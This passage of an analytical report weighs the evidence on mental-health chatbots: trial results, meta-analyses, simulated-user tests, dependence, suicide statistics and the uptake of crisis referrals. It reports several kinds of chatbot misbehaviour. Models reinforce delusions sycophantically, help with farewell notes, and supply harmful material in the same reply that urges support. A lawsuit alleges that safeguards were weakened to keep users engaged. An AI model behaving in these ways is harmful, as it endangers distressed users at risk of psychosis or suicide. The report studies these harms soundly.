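The trial of Therabot, the chatbot that experts had tuned for mental health treatment, found a larger benefit in people who were more unwell. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks of Therabot or to a waitlist. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, gives the average falls in depression scores:

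| Time since the start | Therabot (106 people) | Waitlist (104 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

The waitlist column shows that by eight weeks, people who only waited had improved by more than half as much as people who used Therabot, so a before-and-after score alone can overstate how much the chatbot helped. The difference between the groups is still substantial, and it lasted for at least four weeks after the treatment period ended.

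The trial is a poor guide to what an ordinary chatbot would do for Joan, for two reasons. First, research staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or Therabot replied badly, and nobody will be monitoring Joan's conversation. Second, Heinz and colleagues built Therabot because they thought existing chatbots were inadequate. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes them as writing that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

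The waitlist itself may also inflate the measured benefit. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa et al., 2014) combined trials that treated depression with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Some trials compared therapy with a waitlist and others compared it with no treatment, so the researchers could use the therapy groups to compare the two kinds of control group indirectly. People who received no treatment were more likely to improve substantially than people on a waitlist. The paper therefore suggests that a waitlist may be a nocebo, which is something inert that makes people worse because of what they expect from it.

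Someone who expects treatment next month has a reason to put off other steps, such as seeing a doctor, taking up running again or telling a friend. They may also be disappointed at being randomly assigned to wait. Furukawa and colleagues cautioned that the trials they combined were not of high quality, and the comparison between the control groups was largely indirect, so trials that used waitlists may have differed in other ways. The improvement in the Therabot waitlist group doesn't rule out a waitlist effect, since they might have improved more if nobody had told them to wait. If waiting reduced their improvement by one point, to take an invented figure, Therabot's benefit over no treatment at four weeks would be 2.5 points, about what Kuta and colleagues found.

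The trial by Kuta and colleagues may have a mild version of the same problem. Participants' only reward was free access to ChatMind, which the control group received after the three weeks. So the control group also had something to wait for, even though the paper describes them as receiving no intervention.

Whether to correct for this depends on the user. If the wait for therapy is making Joan put off other things, that is part of what would happen to her without the chatbot. But the many people with depression who see no need for treatment aren't waiting for therapy, so a waitlist trial would overstate how much a chatbot helps them.

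### Chatbots compared with another activity

An active control gives the comparison group something to do or somebody to talk to. This helps show whether any benefit comes from the chatbot itself or would come from any regular, mildly pleasant activity.

The largest and longest recent trial of this kind found no benefit. Gallagher, drawing on the paper in *JAMA Network Open*, reports that the trial included 400 Americans from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Researchers assigned them either to Rosie, a chatbot for mothers, or to a book club that sent a children's book each month. After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, with an interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher. They scored 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. The groups also didn't differ in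 emergency visits, postpartum check-ups or sleep.

This is good evidence that giving a chatbot to a broad group of new mothers doesn't improve their mental health a year later, but it is weak evidence about Joan. Rosie was designed to answer health questions, and the researchers paid people 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45. More importantly, most participants weren't depressed. Their median PHQ-9 score at the start was 3, so half of them couldn't have improved by more than 3 points. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a pilot of the Spanish version, also had low starting scores and included only 30 people. The book club group could also contact the study's staff, which the researchers thought might have narrowed the difference between the groups.

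Within the Rosie group, mothers who used the chatbot more had GAD-7 anxiety scores 1.63 points higher than those who used it less. Anxious mothers probably just ask more questions, but Rosie could also have made them anxious. The trial can't show which, because the researchers randomized who got Rosie, not how much each mother used it.

Fewer trials compare one conversational program with another. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 review of trials in university students, found two, both of which tested a chatbot called MYLO. The pooled effect on depression was 0.17 in favor of the other program, but the interval runs from −0.58 to 0.91, so MYLO could be much better or much worse.

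ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial in which university students in psychological distress who used a conversational AI platform ended up less anxious than those who attended group therapy in person. Group therapy differs from weekly individual sessions with a therapist, and a student who dislikes talking in front of strangers may get little out of it. Still, the result should make us hesitate to assume that every form of human help beats every chatbot.

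### What the pooled trials show

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a November 2026 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of trials of generative chatbots, which compose new text instead of picking replies from a prepared set. The reviewers found 20 randomised trials among 19,475 records. The pooled effect on depression was −0.21 (interval −0.41 to −0.02). The effect on anxiety was −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) and not statistically significant.

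An effect of −0.21 is small. It would be about 1.2 points on the PHQ-9, based on the standard deviation of about 5.7 points implied by the results of Kuta and colleagues. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user would have a lower depression score than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The result also becomes less certain under a stricter method of calculation. A meta-analysis takes a weighted average of the trials' effect sizes:

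pooled effect = Σ*wᵢgᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 / (*vᵢ* + *τ*²)

Here *gᵢ* is the effect size in trial *i*, *vᵢ* is the sampling variance of that estimate, and *τ*² measures how much the true effect varies from one trial to another. Precise trials get more weight. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, where

(standard error)² = 1 / Σ*wᵢ*

This treats *τ*² as if we knew it exactly. In fact the reviewers have to estimate it from the same trials, and with few trials the estimate can be badly off. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method instead looks at how widely the *k* trials scatter around the pooled effect:

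(standard error)² = Σ*wᵢ*(*gᵢ* − pooled effect)² / ((*k* − 1) Σ*wᵢ*)

It also replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier, which would be 2.09 for 20 trials. The interval for depression then runs from −0.46 to 0.04 and includes zero.

The best guess is still −0.21 with the stricter interval, and nearly all of the interval is still on the side of benefit. Yesil's title is right that the trials haven't proved that chatbots work as a therapy on their own, but that isn't proof that they don't.

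The quality of the trials is a bigger worry than the choice of interval. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk, and they rated the overall certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Both methods for calculating the interval account for random error, but not for most of the trials erring in the same direction, which could happen if disappointed users stopped answering questionnaires.

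### Why other reviews report larger effects

Two other meta-analyses put the effect on depression at about twice this size. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 trials with 2,220 participants. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials of chatbots that deliver CBT. An older review of 18 trials, summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found an effect between these two sizes.

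| Review | Trials | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots (Yesil) | 20 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| AI chatbots for depression (Huang and colleagues) | 11 | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | not pooled |
| CBT chatbots (Yuan, Dong and colleagues) | 10 | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| Students, against inactive or minimal controls | 3 for depression, 4 for anxiety | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |
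| Older review of AI chatbots | 18 | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.17) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

The control groups are part of the explanation. In the ten trials of CBT chatbots, the control group got a book or e-book in five, joined a waitlist in three and received conventional care in two. None of them had another chatbot or a person to talk to. The student review reports an effect as large as −0.41 only because it left the two MYLO comparisons out of its average for inactive and minimal controls.

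The chatbots also differ. Eight of the ten CBT chatbots chose their replies from a prepared set and led users through exercises, such as writing down an automatic thought and testing whether it was true. This may work better against depression than open-ended conversation. If so, general-purpose chatbots might help more if they adopted some of these methods. But the reviews can't show this, because the older chatbots may have been compared with weaker alternatives.

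Small trials probably inflate the average too. One of the ten had eight people in its chatbot group and 15 in its comparison group. A trial that small will sometimes show a large benefit by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish it when it does.

The reviews' estimates also differ less than they first appear to. The intervals for the reviews with 10 and 11 trials both include −0.21. Huang and colleagues used the stricter method from the start, so the interval around their larger estimate includes zero. They also report a prediction interval, which is the range where the true effect in a new trial of this kind would probably fall. It runs from −1.50, better than almost any known treatment for depression, to 0.58, which would mean that the chatbot group did clearly worse than the controls. An average of such different results is of limited use to a company assessing its own chatbot.

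The trials in the older review compared chatbots mostly with books, waitlists and no treatment. The closest comparison to a therapist was treatment as usual, in two trials. These trials don't support the review's description of chatbots' effect on depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy. That comparison requires taking the size of therapy's effect from other trials, with different patients and comparators. Kuta and colleagues do something like this when they note that their effects fall within the range typical of psychotherapies, 0.11 to 0.61.

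Four of the five reviews pooled results for anxiety. Three of those four found a smaller effect on anxiety than on depression, and two of those three found no clear effect on anxiety. Joan is lying awake going over a mistake, which is as much worry as low mood, so the depression figures may overstate how much a chatbot would help with the problem that made her open it.

### Older self-guided programs

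Online courses in cognitive behavioral therapy have offered automated help with depression for decades, and researchers have tested them in larger trials than any chatbot has had. *Efficacy of Self-guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in the Treatment of Depressive Symptoms* (Karyotaki et al., 2017) used the individual records of 3,876 people from 13 trials. The courses, which involved no human support, reduced depression by 0.27 standard deviations more than the control conditions did.

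Human support, usually from a coach or therapist who checks the user's progress and answers questions, often for a few minutes a week, improves on this a little. In *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2021), Karyotaki and colleagues estimated that people with such support scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 after treatment than people who worked through a course alone. The researchers found no evidence of a difference six or twelve months after the start. Support made little difference to people whose symptoms were mild at the start, but helped people with starting PHQ-9 scores above 9 more. Joan scored 13, which puts her in the group that would gain from support.

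Digital programs sometimes outperform an active control. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports a trial in distressed breast cancer survivors that compared IntelliCare, a suite of mental health apps, with educational material on a smartphone. The apps reduced anxiety by 1.43 points more than the educational material did (0.38 to 2.49). For depression, the difference was 0.98 points and fell just short of statistical significance.

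The average benefit of generative chatbots, −0.21, is about what a self-guided online course achieves. This weakens the argument that people like Joan would have no help without a chatbot, since some of them could use a course that has far better evidence behind it. A reply that declined to discuss her feelings but helped her start such a course might do her about as much good over a month, if she did the course. That is a big condition, because Huang and colleagues describe dropout as a persistent problem for digital programs, and hardly anyone wants to start a course at twenty past one in the morning. The chatbot's advantage may be more that people in distress will use it than that it works better.

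A chatbot could also listen to Joan tonight and suggest the course tomorrow, or take her through one of the course's exercises when she is ready. No trial described here tested a general-purpose chatbot that did both.

### Applying the results to people with no care

For somebody like Joan, a reasonable estimate is that a few weeks of occasional conversations would lower her PHQ-9 score by about one point compared with having no chatbot. Anything from no benefit to a 2.5-point reduction fits the evidence. The lower end reflects the stricter interval and the trials against active controls, and the upper end is what Kuta and colleagues found for ChatGPT. Therabot's 3.5-point reduction seems too high to expect from an unmonitored chatbot.

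The people in these trials resemble Joan only in some ways. Most of Kuta and colleagues' participants had no professional help, because the study excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress. But they weren't looking for treatment, and the researchers recruited some of them through a wellbeing app whose parent company also owns ChatMind. Most participants in the CBT trials had symptoms below the clinical threshold, and many were students. Huang and colleagues left out trials aimed at bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and other psychosis. People with those conditions also use chatbots, often without telling anyone, and we can infer almost nothing about them from the average benefit in these trials.

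Participants also used the chatbots in an unusual way, talking to them on a schedule, with email reminders, whether or not they had anything on their minds. Joan opens hers when she can't sleep. A conversation at the right moment could help more than nine scheduled ones, especially with getting through that night, but a questionnaire about the past two weeks would barely register the effect. The loneliness experiments found this kind of momentary relief. But heavy users have far more than nine short conversations in three weeks, so we can't tell from the trials whether the benefit grows, levels off or reverses with daily use.

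Most of the trials were short. The CBT trials lasted between one and 16 weeks, and the review of generative chatbots found little follow-up beyond three months. Joan has already been on the waiting list for four months. Since many people recover without treatment, a chatbot might only help them improve sooner, but two fewer months of depression would still be a real benefit.

The models studied are also out of date. The participants who used ChatGPT mostly talked to GPT-4o, and most of the CBT chatbots couldn't write their own sentences. Current models are far more capable, and it would be surprising if that didn't help at all in a conversation like Joan's. But it isn't clear that a lack of fluency was what limited the older chatbots. In the November review, generative chatbots seemed more empathetic than rule-based ones and kept users more engaged, but they didn't improve symptoms by a correspondingly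 large amount. A company that believes its new model does better should run a trial in which distressed users who have no therapist get either a general-purpose chatbot or the reply the company would otherwise send.

Even a good trial of that size would miss rare but serious harms. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents among the 104 people they assigned to a chatbot. When no incidents occur among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so their result is compatible with serious harm to almost 3% of users.

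## Estimating how much chatbots harm

Serious harm to 3% of the distressed people who use chatbots would probably outweigh a one-point fall in the average PHQ-9 score, but serious harm to one in a million probably wouldn't. The trials are far too small to tell these rates apart, so evidence about harm has to come from tests of what chatbots write, surveys of heavy users, medical records and individual deaths. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of an expert panel, concludes that chatbots are likely harming people but that nobody can measure how much.

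### How a conversation can do harm

A chatbot could encourage or assist self-harm. It might agree with Joan that nobody would notice if she stopped turning up, or help her write goodbye letters as if her death were a practical matter. Such replies are dangerous mainly to people already at risk, and the chatbot can't determine with certainty whether Joan is one of them.

A chatbot could reinforce a delusion, a false belief that a person holds despite evidence against it. Suppose Joan began to think that a colleague had planted the mistake in Monday's payroll. A sycophantic chatbot might call this plausible. She would take that as outside confirmation and come back with more suspicions, and the chatbot would build on what it had already agreed to. If she stayed up all night discussing it, that could make things worse, since lost sleep is a risk factor for psychosis.

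She could become dependent on the chatbot. If talking to it is easier than ringing the friends she has been avoiding, she may see even less of them and so need the chatbot more.

A chatbot could give a user bad advice, such as telling her that she can safely stop taking a medicine overnight. The harm depends on whether she follows the advice.

The chatbot could also delay Joan's care. She might feel just well enough after each conversation to put off going back to her doctor, or she might tell only the chatbot things that her doctor and sister need to know.

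Dependence and delayed care can happen even if every reply is kind and accurate. Researchers usually test chatbots by looking for bad replies, and that method will miss both harms.

### What the research covers

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers on chatbots built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and lists 22 types of risk and harm. All 22 come from the 32 papers that report no data of their own, so the list doesn't establish that chatbots cause these harms. It includes suicide and psychosis, but also chatbots' lack of genuine empathy, the use of private conversations for marketing, and an oversupply of chatbots that leaves people unsure which one to use.

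The papers mention data security and privacy most often (13 papers), followed by false information and bias (12 each). Nine mention the danger to people with severe conditions or thoughts of suicide. These counts reflect what researchers worry about. Diel and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how often the harms occur and how much they affect users.

The other 87 papers are more focused, but few of them measure harm to anybody's mental health.

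| Topic | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument and commentary only |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tested chatbots' replies to invented messages |
| Relying on chatbots to think | 15 | A mixture, including 3 experiments |
| Dependence on chatbots | 36 | 19 looked for correlations in one-off surveys |
| Chatbots and psychosis | 7 | 6 were argument only |

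The strongest evidence of cause and effect concerns people who hand tasks such as essay writing to a chatbot and then do worse at them. That matters for schools but has little to do with Joan. Diel and colleagues found no research on how bad advice and sycophancy from chatbots affect users' symptoms. The one survey they found of ordinary users' experience of harmful content suggested that such experiences were uncommon.

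We can't tell from the review whether chatbots do more harm than good, because it deliberately left out papers on benefits. It also included papers that hadn't been peer reviewed and didn't assess the quality of any of them.

### Tests with simulated users

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran the largest test of what chatbots write to people in crisis. Its results, published in August 2026, cover more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 simulated users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user reach another person, and automated judges scored the conversations for them. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the other seven are more exploratory.

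Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users connect with human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A user's risk may therefore depend a lot on which model they use, even among the newest ones.

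Most of the remaining failures happened when a model treated the user's situation as a task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and sometimes helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) adds that a model may urge the user to seek support and supply the harmful material in the same reply. A company that only checked for a crisis referral would count such a reply as a success.

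Other tests are less encouraging about newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026), which grew out of real episodes of psychological harm, found that newer and larger models weren't consistently less prone to behaviours linked to delusions, and that harmful replies became substantially more common as conversations got longer. Conversation length may explain part of the disagreement with Transluce, whose test conversations averaged about 20 messages, while somebody who talks to a chatbot every night for a year will write thousands. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the same model service twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Any company relying on published results therefore needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes its model.

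Chatbots also struggle with subtle distress. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by Mpathic, a Seattle company, in which six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but did worse when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. They might miss a remark like Joan's about not turning up. The evidence on referrals is somewhat mixed. The National Academy of Medicine's panel heard that ChatGPT and Gemini do well at pointing people to resources, while *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports newer research in which chatbots spotted distress but often failed to refer users anywhere.

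None of these percentages measures how many real users come to harm. Transluce made many of its simulated users difficult on purpose, so a model that failed in 10% of its conversations might fail in a far smaller share of real ones. The test of older models used the developer interface because the public apps no longer offer them, and those apps may have had extra safeguards. Most importantly, simulated users can't be hurt. To estimate harm from the rate of bad replies, we would need to know how often real people ignore such replies, argue with them, or act on them.

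### Dependence on chatbots

To study dependence, researchers have to follow users instead of reading chatbots' replies. In one survey reviewed by Diel and colleagues, 76% of 1,000 chatbot users scored as lightly or moderately dependent. That figure is hard to interpret because researchers have mostly adapted their questionnaires from ones about smartphones and other technology, and nobody has checked the scores against clinical assessments. Someone who uses a chatbot daily and would miss it could score as dependent without being any worse off.

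The best-known experiment is a 2025 trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to type or speak to ChatGPT, and to discuss different kinds of subject with it, over four weeks. Diel and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on psychosocial measures such as loneliness and contact with other people, and were more dependent on it.

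Only the first result comes from randomisation. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, so the second result has the same weakness as the finding that mothers who used Rosie more were more anxious. The trial is therefore not randomised evidence that heavy use harms people.

The randomised result doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either, because every group used it and the trial had no comparison with people who went without a chatbot. Researchers could test whether heavy use causes harm by randomly assigning some willing participants a daily time limit and seeing whether they end up less lonely than the rest.

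In a study of 3,843 adolescents, those with more anxiety and depression at the start were more likely to be dependent on chatbots later, but those who were more dependent at the start didn't go on to have more anxiety and depression. This suggests that distress leads to dependence more than the reverse. But the researchers surveyed the adolescents only twice, and dependence could still cause them to lose friends without showing up as depression.

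Dependence also puts users at risk of harm when the chatbot goes away. Researchers interviewed 58 users of a companion app called Soulmate after it shut down, and some described a loss like the death of a loved one. If Joan relied on a chatbot for a year and the company then made it decline to help her, the company couldn't assume she would be back where she started.

### The missing denominator

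A rate of harm is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed. Most evidence of harm includes only an incomplete count of the people harmed.

Medical records are good evidence that clinicians are seeing patients whom chatbots seem to have harmed, but they don't show how common this harm is. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that researchers screened the health records of nearly 54,000 patients and found cases in which chatbot use appeared to have made patients worse, mainly by worsening delusions. Dividing the number of cases by 54,000 wouldn't give the risk of using a chatbot, because many of those patients may never have used one. Clinicians also record chatbot use only when they hear about it, which is more likely when something has gone wrong.

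To help with the denominator, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 what percentage of ChatGPT's users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts the percentages into numbers of people, using the company's total of 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in a user's conversations that week | Share of users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
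| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reported more than one billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them still show signs of suicidal planning, that is more than 1.5 million people a week, but the share may have changed.

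The 1.2 million is an estimate of how many people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT each week. People often quote it as a measure of harm, but it includes people ChatGPT helped and people it made no difference to. It also counts only those who say something explicit (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025), so it would probably leave Joan out. Platformer cites a finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year and a high-risk age group, so the two aren't directly comparable, but plainly many people with such thoughts don't state them to ChatGPT in any given week. The 1.2 million estimate comes from OpenAI's automated classifiers, which outsiders haven't verified.

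The next thing to know is how often ChatGPT replies badly to those 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says an update cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. The number of people affected depends on the rate before the update. Suppose, with invented rates, that each person gets one important reply:

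| Bad replies before the update | Bad replies after it | People who get one each week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% to 3.5% | 24,000 to 42,000 |
| 1% | 0.2% to 0.35% | 2,400 to 4,200 |

Even these would be counts of bad replies, not of people harmed. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a bad reply. According to Platformer, those on OpenAI's advisory panel disagreed about whether a response was desirable as much as 29% of the time.

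### Why deaths can't reveal the net effect

Deaths are at least easier to define than bad replies, so it might seem that we could just count suicides among chatbot users. The trouble is that many users would die by suicide whatever the chatbot did. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate, then among 800 million of them there would be

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year.

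Most of these people might have used ChatGPT only for work or recipes. But some would have told it how they felt, so even if it had no effect on anybody, some people would have talked to it shortly before they died.

Suppose that ChatGPT changes the suicide rate among its users by 1%, which would mean 720 more or 720 fewer deaths a year. Either would matter a great deal, but we would have almost no chance of noticing. If the users' underlying rate were 8.9 per 100,000 instead of 9, the expected number of deaths would fall by 800. Nobody knows the rate that precisely, since ChatGPT's users differ from the world population in age, country and other ways. With a billion users, a 1% change would be 900 deaths out of an expected 90,000, and it would be just as hard to detect.

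Case reports can't establish how much chatbots harm. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counted 11 suicides linked to chatbots since March 2023, and stressed that a link doesn't prove cause. If 72,000 users die by suicide each year, 11 die about every 80 minutes. The 11 known cases are therefore equally compatible with chatbots causing hundreds of deaths a year that nobody has traced to them and with chatbots preventing hundreds.

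News reports miss some of the deaths that chatbots contribute to and almost all of the deaths they prevent, so the two errors don't cancel out. A death reaches the news if the family finds the conversations and talks to a lawyer or a journalist. A person who survived a crisis usually has nothing to report and can't be sure what would have happened without the chatbot.

A randomised trial would avoid these problems if it could be big enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual threshold of statistical significance, each of two groups needs roughly

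*n* = 15.7 / (*r* × *c*²)

people for a year, where *r* is the yearly suicide rate and *c* is the proportional change. With a rate of 9 per 100,000 and a 1% change, that is about 1.7 billion people in each group, which is more people than ChatGPT is known to have as users. A 10% change would need about 17 million in each.

A trial could be smaller if it enrolled only people at high risk. If, hypothetically, 500 in 100,000 of them died by suicide each year, the trial would need about 314,000 people in each group to detect a 10% change. OpenAI's figures suggest that enough such people use ChatGPT. But the company would have to link users to death records with their consent, and it could ethically compare only replies that it had good reason to think were safe. A trial that counted suicide attempts could be smaller still, because attempts are more common than deaths.

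### What a single case can establish

Adam Raine was a teenager who died by suicide after asking ChatGPT for help. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI. Platformer reports that their amended complaint accuses the company of shortening its safety testing, weakening its safeguards against self-harm to keep users engaged, and instructing the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. OpenAI contested the suit.

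A case like this can establish a mechanism, because conversation logs record what the user disclosed, what the chatbot replied and how the replies changed over weeks, which no survey does. A case can also establish a preventable failure, if the chatbot had clear warning of the danger and a safer reply was available. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* concedes in general terms that there have been moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", and lists safeguards in long conversations among the things to fix.

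It is harder to establish what would have happened to Adam Raine if ChatGPT had behaved differently. Ending the conversation might have led him to talk to his parents or left him alone, so instructing ChatGPT not to end it isn't obviously wrong. Whether it was wrong depends on what ChatGPT said in the rest of the conversation.

Sophie Rottenberg's death at 29 raises a similar question about secrecy. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She had both professional help and people who cared about her, so no care is the wrong baseline for her. If she would otherwise have told one of them, the chatbot may have deprived her of her best chance of getting help. If she would have told nobody, the danger could only have been detected in her conversations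 with ChatGPT, and the failure was that nothing it said got her to a person who could help.

We can't work out a chatbot's net effect from cases of harm alone, however many we collect. Suppose one chatbot causes 100 deaths a year and prevents 300, while another causes 100 and prevents none. Each would leave 100 grieving families and 100 sets of transcripts, and we could study every transcript without learning which chatbot had also prevented deaths.

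Companies sometimes have reason to welcome this uncertainty, because they can respond to any particular death by pointing to all the people their product may have helped. But a company should fix a preventable cause of death even if the product's net effect is unknown. Airbags saved many more people than they killed, but manufacturers still had to redesign them after learning that they could kill children and small adults. Similarly, if a chatbot helps a suicidal person write a farewell note, the developer should fix that whether or not the chatbot saves lives overall, because it can help people without that fault.

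This argument works for repairs that take little away from other users. One such repair seems to be the "safety summaries" that OpenAI added to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time. OpenAI reports that replies in everyday chats stayed broadly comparable, and that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. It also says that subtle signals scattered across many messages remain difficult to catch. Responding to a death by having a chatbot decline every conversation about suicide would be very different, because it would change what happens to more than a million people a week, and the death wouldn't show whether more of them would live as a result.

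## Estimating what happens when a chatbot declines

If ChatGPT refused to talk to anyone who brought up suicidal thoughts, it would turn away more than a million people a week. No published study seems to have followed a large group of users after a refusal to find out how many call a crisis line, contact someone they know, reword the message, try another chatbot or do nothing further.

Researchers have the best data on calls to crisis lines, though mostly from people who saw the number on a web page rather than in a chatbot's reply. The best evidence on switching to another chatbot is the survey of Ash's former users, 27% of whom had turned mainly to general-purpose AI. A company could use its own logs to count how often users reword their requests. Stopping is the hardest response to interpret, because the company can't distinguish a user who has fallen asleep from one who has got worse.

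### How many people use a crisis referral

The most direct measurement comes from search advertising. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, advertised the American suicide hotline for 16 days in 2019 to people who searched for terms related to suicide. Google showed the ad 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times, and those clicks led to 101 calls to the hotline, which is 15% of clicks and 0.6% of the times the ad was shown.

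A chatbot's referral would probably do better than the ad campaign's 0.6%, because one person can see the same ad several times in an evening and some of the people searching are students or worried relatives. Google also often shows the hotline's number in a banner above the ads, so some people may have called from there. Still, the campaign suggests that most people who see a hotline number don't call it. A second campaign, in Australia, linked to a website with personal stories, calming activities and links to services. Only 1.2% of showings led to any real engagement, which included staying on the site for two minutes.

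The wording of an offer affects who takes it up. Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*, compared ads that named suicide with ads that didn't. Among people who had searched for things like loneliness or debt, naming suicide cut engagement from 1.12% to 0.59%. Among people whose searches were explicitly suicidal, it raised engagement from 1.10% to 2.13%. The researchers ran the two sets of ads five months apart, so something else may have changed. Joan's message is closer to the searches about loneliness. If the chatbot sends her straight to a suicide hotline, she may assume it is for somebody else.

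About 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch national suicide prevention helpline's website. Some 70% score as having severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% continue to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) asked people with severe suicidal thoughts who were reluctant to talk to a counsellor why they might not want to. The most common answer was that their problems weren't serious enough. Half the participants then got a short message addressing the reason they gave, and the other half got the usual advice.

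The tailored message didn't get more people to contact the helpline straight away. Among those who finished the trial, 33% of the people who got the tailored message clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 36% of those who got the usual advice. The tailored group did say they were a little more likely to contact it later.

Both figures are far above 10%, which may be the more useful finding. The trial ended with two buttons, one to exit and one to reach the helpline, so showing people the option may matter more than arguing for it. More than a third of participants dropped out, but even if none of them clicked the helpline button, 22% of everyone in the trial clicked it. However, these people had agreed to take part in a study. The helpline is also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell who went on to talk to a counsellor.

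We know even less about referrals elsewhere online. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) notes that many social media platforms automatically show hotlines to users who post about suicide, but that little research has examined whether young people use them.

### Why people at high risk may be less likely to call

Average uptake of a chatbot's referrals could hide low uptake among people with more severe symptoms, who tend to be less willing to seek help. Psychologists call this tendency help negation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites it, along with evidence that many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis never attend their follow-up appointments. Those patients had already seen hospital staff, so it would be surprising if people followed a chatbot's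 written referral more often.

Suppose a chatbot refers 1,000 distressed users to care (the numbers here are invented). 900 of them are mildly distressed, and 10% of that group follow the referral. The other 100 are severely distressed, and 2% of them follow it. The company would record an uptake of 9.2%, but only two of the 100 people who most needed the referral would have followed it.

The evidence for help negation is mixed. In the Dutch trial, people with higher scores for suicidal thoughts were about as likely to click as people with lower ones, although everyone in the trial had a high score. Nepal and colleagues also cite a review which found that programmes that encourage people to seek help improve their attitudes but, on average, not their behaviour. Similarly, the tailored message in the Dutch trial changed what people said they would do later but not what they did.

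### What crisis lines achieve for people who call

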